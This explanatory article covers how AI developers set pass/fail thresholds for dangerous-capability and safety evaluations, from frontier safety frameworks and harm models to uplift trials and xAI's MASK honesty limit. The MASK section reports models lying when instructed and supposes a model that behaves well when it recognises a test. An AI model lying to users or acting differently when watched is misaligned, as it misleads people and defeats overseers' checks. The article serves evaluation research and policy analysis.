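# Single pass/fail thresholds in AI capability and safety evaluation, and how well they hold up over time

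## What a pass/fail threshold is and where AI evaluation uses one

A pass/fail threshold is a rule that bases a decision on whether a single test result falls above or below a fixed value. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use such rules to decide whether a new model may go on sale as it is or needs extra protection first. Lawmakers in California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to have them.

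Suppose a company worries that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It plans to ask the model 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and decides in advance that if the model answers 60 or more correctly, it will delay release until engineers have added safeguards. The concern is help for an attacker. Nobody can measure that directly without an attack, so the company measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the concern. Here the proxy is skill at laboratory troubleshooting, and the 100 questions are the test. The cutoff, the score at which the decision changes, is 60. A model that scores 60 or more has crossed the cutoff, and the consequence is the delay and the added safeguards. A model that scores below 60 receives clearance, meaning that it may go ahead without further safeguards.

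Companies set the rule in advance partly because safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks can take a long time to build. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, adds in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc without predefined thresholds.

Crossing a threshold seldom leads straight to a ban. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two steps. The developer first checks whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training. Developers therefore usually use a single capability score to decide how much scrutiny a model gets, then make a broader judgement about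 what to do with it.

### The two errors

A cutoff can fail by clearing a model that is dangerous in the relevant sense, which is a missed danger, or by flagging one that is not, which is a false alarm.

Imagine that ten models take the 100-question test and that an all-knowing observer can tell which of them would really help an amateur. The six harmless models score 31, 38, 44, 52, 58 and 63. The four dangerous ones score 55, 66, 72 and 81. The company's errors then depend on where it puts the cutoff:

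| Cutoff | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 3 (scores 52, 58, 63) |
| 60 | 1 (score 55) | 1 (score 63) |
| 70 | 2 (scores 55, 66) | none |

Because the two groups' scores overlap between 55 and 63, no cutoff classifies every model correctly. Lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous models but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a test that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors at once. Unlike the observer, a real company sees the scores without knowing which models are dangerous, so it cannot count its own mistakes.

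According to the Frontier Model Forum, missing a danger delays protections, while a false alarm leads to premature investment in safeguards. The harms at issue may be irreversible, which favors a low cutoff. But the biological skill that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop drugs, and a false alarm may keep drug developers from getting that help.

Reaching the cutoff is a bad result in a test of dangerous capability but a good one in a test of safe behaviour, so "pass" is ambiguous. In a test of safe behaviour, testers send the model requests it should decline, and the company might require it to decline at least 98 percent of them. Careless testing makes a model too easy to clear in both kinds of test, because poor prompting lowers its capability score and weak attempts to persuade it to comply raise its refusal rate.

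### Rule-out tests

Many tests of dangerous capability are rule-out tests, meaning that a low score is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about failed laboratory procedures is very unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through a whole project. A model that answers them well may still lack other abilities the project requires, such as correcting a beginner's mistakes over several weeks.

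Such tests were a sensible starting point because they cost little to rerun on each new model, and a low score was enough to conclude that a model was not dangerous. To show that a model is dangerous, a developer needs a test closer to real conditions, such as a trial with human novices or an attack on a realistic computer network.

The inference from a low score holds only if the testers got the model's best performance. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, tuning and computing budget to draw out that performance. In October 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

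Rule-out tests become less conclusive as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." It published this on the web page where it has logged changes to its safety policy since 2023 (Anthropic, 2023).

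OpenAI met the same difficulty in August with Astra, then an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, but it provisionally treated the threshold as crossed. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

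### Kinds of trigger

Benchmark scores are the simplest trigger. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like the 100 questions above. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, includes numerical limits of this kind in its framework, though most companies avoid them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 30, 2026 by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want common benchmarks that use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

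Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For two pieces with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent on average to choosing among four equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a model would cross such a cutoff by falling below it. The measure is general and precise but only distantly related to any particular harm, which may be why OpenAI would not use it alone. Anews reports no figure for the cutoff.

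Far more often, the threshold is a capability described in words, and evaluators use scores to help judge whether a model has it. OpenAI's current Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, is defined without a score. A model reaches it if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. In *Path to Astra*, posted on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that after further evaluations it believed Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

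Uplift, the third trigger, is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other tools alone. Researchers can measure it in a trial. For example, if 12 of 40 novices finish a laboratory task with the model's help and 6 of 40 finish it with only a search engine, the model has raised the success rate from 15 to 30 percent. Google DeepMind defines its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

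The result of an uplift trial depends on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. As other companies' models become publicly available, the same model may show a large uplift on OpenAI's comparison and almost none on Amazon's.

Regulators have also set thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Compute is easy to count, but the Frontier Model Forum recommends it only as a first filter because it can lead to both errors, missing small models that may have harmful capabilities and flagging many large ones that may be benign.

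In principle, a company could set a limit on risk itself instead of using these proxies, as aviation regulators do when they specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum grants that this would link a threshold most directly to societal harm. But advanced AI lacks the long record of failures that aviation can learn from. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, easier to measure than risk and closer to harm than compute. That reasoning is sensible, but it does not establish how closely any given test tracks the capability.

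### A short history

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, "frontier" meaning the most advanced models of the day. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind later with its Frontier Safety Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, including thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and four more joined afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

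The practice then entered law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In the passages that METR reproduces, both texts leave the choice of threshold to the developer.

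The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its framework by May 26, 2026, when version 3.3 took effect, including a comprehensive rewrite in February. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, but in August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI did so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a text that largely dates from 2023. A comparison published in July 2026 used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025.

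### Written thresholds and numerical cutoffs

Almost none of these documents contains a number like the 60 in the invented example. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force until February 2026, set one of its thresholds at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons of mass destruction. To apply this written threshold, somebody has to choose the people, the task, the comparison tools and the test, decide how large an improvement counts as significant, and pick the matching score. Two competent teams could get different cutoffs from the same sentence, and a model may score below the company's cutoff and still do what the sentence describes.

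Some companies, including Microsoft, deliberately use qualitative thresholds. Microsoft's framework defends them as offering flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. However, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that third parties cannot easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests. The paper also warns of a race to the bottom, in which a company with vaguer triggers puts pressure on companies with stricter ones. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the additional harm to be expected, and the paper concludes that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

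A threshold that includes a number can still be ambiguous and hard to apply. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. Someone still has to measure that progress and work out how much of it is due to AI.

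It has proved hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain.

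Days later, Anthropic itself declared that the threshold on doubled progress had been met, in a November 10 stock-market filing quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in a technical report, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

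## How the cutoff is chosen

A company whose policy refers to "significant" help for weapon-makers still has to decide whether that means a score of 50, 60 or 70. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or measures any particular risk. This order makes it harder to choose criteria to suit the product being assessed.

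A company can set a cutoff by working back from the harm it wants to prevent, using the score of human experts, asking a panel of judges, or weighing the consequences of wrongly passing a model against those of wrongly failing one. xAI gave no such reasoning for its limit on dishonest answers, which is one of the few numerical limits a developer has published.

### Working back from harm

Anterola and colleagues propose deriving thresholds for misuse from expected harm. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and estimate for each one

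expected yearly harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. They do this for a world with the AI model and for a world without it, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences over all pathways.

One of their ten cyber pathways is ransomware and similar intrusions at large companies. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, leads to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60 percent succeed. That adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten pathways, public access to such a model adds $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion.

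The authors decide by comparing the added harm with $1 billion, a figure from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53. To meet this cutoff, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to roughly 1.5 percent (1 / 67.9) of what public release gives them.

Cyberattacks happen all the time, so there is data to fill in the formula for cyber risk. Victim surveys and security spending give a rough total for the damage, and the FBI alone received complaints about $16.6 billion of losses in 2024. A 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network provides a realistic test. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, hence the 60 percent.

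Even so, much of the calculation is guesswork, as the paper acknowledges. The $500 billion baseline has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the figures for the ten pathways were chosen to add up to it. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. The $1 billion benchmark refers in the statute to a single incident, while the paper's totals cover a year of mostly small ones. The paper puts the chance that a corporate intrusion succeeds at 60 percent, but its second estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, is 8.4 percent. Using that estimate would reduce the contribution of the two corporate pathways from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The paper therefore makes only one strong claim, that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion wherever the baseline lies in its confidence interval.

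That claim does not help anyone choose a cutoff score for the simulated attack. Even for a model that never completes the attack, the formula gives about $49.9 billion of added harm, nearly all of it from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes. The total is far above $1 billion at every possible score, so no score marks the point where the risk becomes unacceptable.

The paper ultimately bases its proposed cutoff on an observed jump in capability rather than on its harm model. It would require stronger safeguards once an AI model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, on a fixed computing budget, because no model before 2026 had completed it at all. According to the paper, this cutoff would stand even if the harm figures changed. The harm model is still useful for showing which facts matter, especially who gets access to the AI model.

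The paper gives no number for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is close to zero, nobody has observed a complete attack from which to estimate P, and h is a hypothetical death toll. Instead, the paper splits an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. The physical stages keep the product small even if AI makes the planning stage easy. If the whole chain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and AI doubles the chance at the planning stage, the overall chance rises only to 2 in 10,000, though even that increase matters when the attack could cause a pandemic.

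The physical stages may also be less of an obstacle than they look, because an attacker who fails at one route can try another. With three independent routes to a pathogen, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Experts can estimate such figures, but nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened. The authors also know of no biological test that covers the whole chain, still leaves room for models to improve, and has been validated across companies. (For automated AI research, where no single route to harm applies, they propose a limit on the rate of progress instead.)

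The result also depends on what counts as the world without AI, just as an uplift trial's result depends on its comparison tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a comparison with tools that keep improving can hide a dangerous rise in absolute capability, while a comparison fixed at a certain year may no longer reflect the risks people actually face, and the brief doesn't choose between them.

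### Borrowing a human score

A company can avoid estimating harm by asking how well people do on the same test. In February 2025 xAI published a draft Risk Management Framework that listed example cutoffs for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, each beside a reference score:

| Test | Example cutoff | Reference score | Cutoff as a share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 68% |
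| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | 79% (experts) | 63% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in protocols) | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 52% |
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice biosecurity questions) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 79% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% (leading model in 2024) | 86% |
| WMDP-Cyber (multiple-choice cybersecurity questions) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 90% |

A human reference makes a cutoff easy to understand. A reader who knows nothing about virology tests can see that 15 percent is somewhat below what a specialist scores. But the draft does not explain why the cutoff is two-thirds of the experts' score on one test and half on another. The last three tests use another AI model as the reference, which shows what was normal at the time but not what was dangerous.

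xAI's cutoffs were also not triggers for adding safeguards. Under the draft, xAI would regard its safeguards as adequate only if the model, with those safeguards in place, stayed within the limits. The best models of January 2025 already scored 35.4 percent on the virology test, so a comparable Grok model would have needed to lose some of its knowledge or decline to answer. A model that declined the questions as written could meet the limit even if a determined user could get the same answers by rewording them.

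The larger weakness is the assumption that danger begins near the experts' score. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities, yet they can do the laboratory work, whereas a model with the same score has shown only that it can answer some of the questions. The scores alone don't establish whether doing well on the test goes along with success in a laboratory. Anterola and colleagues report that by April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about 52 percent, more than twice the experts' average. They treat expert-level performance on the test as a precondition for danger rather than a trigger, because the leading models have already reached it.

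### Asking a panel of judges

Bodies that license nurses or teachers also have to choose pass marks, and specialists in educational testing have developed formal methods for doing so. In the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, a panel of experienced judges imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The panel averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark. If the averages for a five-question test are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the pass mark is 3 out of 5.

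In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the work of real candidates sort them into competent and not yet competent without looking at their test scores. Both groups then take the test, and the examiners put the pass mark where it best separates them, often where the two score distributions cross. The invented example of ten models and an all-knowing observer followed the same logic.

To apply the Angoff method to a test of dangerous capability, judges would have to imagine a model that is just barely able to guide an amateur through building a weapon. They would have no agreed example of such a model to work from, whereas nursing examiners have met many borderline nurses. Judges' sense of difficulty also comes from experience with people, but a model may recall an obscure fact that most students wouldn't know and then fail at a simple step that any technician would get right.

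The contrasting-groups method needs models that evaluators have already sorted into dangerous and harmless by some means other than the test. A company could sort them with uplift trials, in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with each of a dozen models. It would group the models by how much they helped, then find the test score that best separates the two groups. But a dozen such trials would be expensive, and a dozen models would give only a rough cutoff. The company would also still face its original question of how much help makes a model dangerous.

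AI risk assessment now uses a related method, the Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Anterola and colleagues draw on an earlier study that used such a panel to estimate how much AI would help criminals attack smaller companies with ransomware. These experts estimated the chance that an attack would succeed, whereas Angoff judges estimate the chance of a correct answer, so somebody still had to connect the experts' estimates to test scores. Such panels show the reasoning behind a number and how far experts disagree. However, experts who agree closely may still share a mistake, particularly in biology, where there are no past attacks to correct it.

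### Weighing the costs of error

Decision theory has a rule for how sure a company should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the company knows. Let C_FA be the loss from a false alarm and C_MD the loss from a missed danger.

If the company adds safeguards, it wastes C_FA whenever the model is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it clears the model, it suffers C_MD whenever the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is p × C_MD. Acting is at least as good as clearing the model when

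(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_MD,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_MD).

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once p reaches 1 / 21, or about 4.8 percent. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and if a missed danger is 100 times as bad, it is about 1 percent. On this reasoning, a company should add safeguards if it cannot bring the probability of danger below a few percent, even if it has not shown that the model is dangerous. OpenAI did roughly this when it treated Astra as having reached the Critical level before confirming that it had.

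The rule gives a probability, which a company still has to translate into a score. This is easy with the ten invented models because the observer knows which ones are dangerous. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed danger as 20, the weighted total of errors is 3 at a cutoff of 50 (three false alarms), 21 at a cutoff of 60 (one of each error) and 40 at a cutoff of 70 (two missed dangers). The cutoff of 50 is the best of the three as long as a missed danger counts more than twice as much as a false alarm. A real company has to estimate how likely danger is at each score, and few models have ever been proved dangerous or harmless.

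The relative harm of a false alarm and a missed danger is just as hard to estimate. A company can estimate what a month's delay would cost in lost sales, but to estimate the harm from a missed danger it needs the expected-harm model, which lacks figures for biology. The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. The company bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while strangers would bear most of the harm from an attack. If the company would bear only a tenth of that harm and counts only its own losses, a ratio of 20 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1, and under the same rule it would wait until the probability of danger reaches 33 percent. This is a good reason for outsiders to have a say in the cutoff.

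The simple version also assumes that safeguards remove the danger completely. If they prevent only half the harm, the benefit of acting halves and the cutoff rises from 4.8 to about 9.1 percent, so the company would use weaker safeguards less readily. However, the rule as written compares only two options, and if the safeguards are weak the company ought to consider a third, such as not releasing the model.

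### Leaving a margin

Among the ten invented models, a cutoff of 55 would work better than 50, missing no dangerous models and giving only two false alarms. But 55 is the lowest score of any dangerous model in the group, and the next dangerous model might score 54. A company can allow for this with a safety margin, which is the gap between the score at which it thinks danger begins and the lower score at which it acts.

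Part of the margin has to cover progress between tests. Suppose danger begins at a score of 60 and scores rise by two points a month. A company that tests every three months should put its cutoff at 54, so that a model just below the cutoff cannot reach 60 before the next test. If it tests every six months, it needs a cutoff of 48. It might lower the cutoff further in case its testers failed to get the model's best performance or users later find better ways to use it, though each extra point of margin brings more false alarms.

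The calculation depends on how fast scores will rise, which is hard to predict. In its original policy, Anthropic promised a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that its tests should give warning while a model was still well below the scale of one with the dangerous capability. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative predictions later.

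The same update lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. That aim is reasonable, but a longer interval calls for a larger margin, and Anthropic had just explained that it could not measure its existing margin. A promised multiple such as six is reliable only if the forecast used to support it is accurate.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

By August 2025 xAI had dropped the draft's cutoffs for dangerous knowledge and skill. The Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published that month set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer less than 5% of restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK had to be below 50%. The MASK limit was xAI's only numerical limit for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The draft had already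 given "<50%" as an example, and neither document explains the choice.

MASK consists of about 1,000 questions and compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For example, testers might give a model a report that a bridge failed its safety inspection, then ask whether the bridge passed. They then ask again after telling the model to act as the city's press officer and reassure the public. If the model says "no" the first time and "yes" the second, it has lied. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* describes MASK as only a first step.

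Critics of the limit argued that MASK has little to do with catastrophic risk, since it mostly measures whether a model will put an instruction ahead of the truth. The worrying case for loss of control is a model that pursues its own aims but behaves well while people are watching. Such a model could do well on MASK by recognising the test, and xAI's framework itself warns that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. An honest model could also still be dangerous in other ways.

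The cutoff was also very lenient. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model that lied in 45 percent of cases, evaded the question in 40 percent and told the truth in only 15 percent would have met the condition.

The defence of a concrete number is that outsiders can check it, and they soon did. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, reports that the coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK, far above the limit. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that the risk was low because it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and people would use it mainly for coding. These reasons may be sensible, but the framework made no exception for them. If the rule had been vaguer, nobody outside the company could have shown that xAI had broken it.

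Later models came close to the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the rate rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning on and 0.46 with it off. Microsoft's model catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives Grok 4 Fast a rate of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without. Grok 4 Fast was therefore under the limit with reasoning and over it without, and the framework did not specify which setting counted.

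Outsiders can check a limit only if they can run the test. MASK is public, but xAI's 1-in-20 limit was based on restricted queries from an internal benchmark it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. That limit was also weaker than it sounds, because users can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are not really independent, but an average over a fixed list of questions is still a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

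In December 2025, xAI renamed the document its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and kept both limits unchanged (xAI, 2025). By April 2026 it was using "a modified version" of MASK, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A rate of 50 percent on the modified test may not mean the same as 50 percent on the original, which makes the unchanged limit harder to interpret.

The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 drops both limits and has no other numerical cutoff. In it, xAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size, and says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI still tests for honesty, and in August it corrected the MASK results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), five days after the card's original date. But releasing another model that lied on 71.9 percent of the questions would no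 longer break a published rule.

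## Whether the score predicts what happens outside the test

A cutoff protects people only if the score is related to the harm. Predictive validity is the testing term for how well a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. A university can measure the predictive validity of its entrance exam by comparing students' exam scores with their grades a year later.

An AI company could do something similar with uplift trials. Suppose it gives five models a written biology test, then has novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with each model's help:

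| Model | Test score (x) | Novices who succeed (y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 14% |
| C | 50% | 12% |
| D | 60% | 18% |
| E | 70% | 16% |

The usual measure of how closely two such columns go together is the correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the column averages, here 50 and 14. The top comes to 160 and the bottom to √(1,000 × 40) = 200, so r is 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that no straight line through them helped to predict success.

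A correlation of 0.8 is high, but it shows only that the test ranks the models fairly well. If 15 percent of novices succeed with just a search engine, then models A, B and C do not help, and model D, the most helpful, raises the success rate by three percentage points. To choose a cutoff, the company needs to know how much a model with a given score helps novices, as well as how the models rank.

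Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why a test score may not predict performance outside the test. A model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60 percent of further questions from the same set, but attackers do not draw their tasks from that set. Anterola and colleagues face this problem when they judge AI agents' hacking ability by results on a simulated corporate network. They call the simulation the best public proxy available, but not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime.

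### When the outcome almost never happens

Universities have thousands of graduates to learn from, but nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks with AI help, and we can learn little from a record without attacks. Suppose 20 models are in public use for three years, or 60 model-years, and no attack occurs. If each model carried an independent 5 percent chance of an attack per year, the chance of seeing no attacks would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. At 1 percent per year, it would be about 55 percent. The absence of attacks is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk much above 5 percent per model, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 1 in a million.

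Safeguards make the outcome even harder to observe. When a model crosses the cutoff, the company adds protections, and if no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was harmless or the protections worked.

Researchers therefore study outcomes between the test and the harm, such as whether novices can do laboratory work or whether professionals would accept a piece of code. These studies cannot establish that a cutoff predicts catastrophe, but they can reveal when a score fails to predict these intermediate outcomes.

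### From virology questions to laboratory work

By early 2025 the best models scored well above expert virologists on a written test of practical laboratory questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such models help beginners with laboratory work. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

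The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

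The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With only nine successes in total, the trial can't rule out that AI made a difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if 6.6 percent is the true rate without AI, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to about 17 percent. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that at the observed success rates, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

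Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

To use more of this information, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, if the model is right) runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a result specified in advance. Together, the findings make it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success at such tasks, though a doubling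 remains possible.

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why high test scores led to so little success. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. On the DNA task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

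The trial may also understate what AI can do for a determined attacker. Training lasted only four hours, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and models have improved since. Its authors advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects the trial was easier than a real project, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process.

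The trial compared AI with no AI and let participants switch freely between models, so it cannot show whether a model that scores 50 percent on a virology test helps novices more than one that scores 30 percent. This also limits its use for choosing a cutoff. Testing for that difference would require a separate group for each model. At about 75 people per group, comparing five models and an internet-only group would take roughly 450 participants.

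### Code that passes the tests

Software offers much more data, because professionals review code every day. It also matters for safety, because several companies have thresholds for AI that can automate AI research, and coding benchmarks are an obvious proxy for part of that ability.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, writes a change to the code and gets credit if the code passes a set of automated tests. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact.

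METR's *Research Update* (2025) uses 18 real tasks from two large projects to compare two standards: whether an agent's code works and whether people can use it as is. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that people couldn't easily use without changes, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality. The 18 tasks show that the problem exists, but they are too few to measure how large it is.

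A follow-up in March 2026 covered 95 SWE-bench tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

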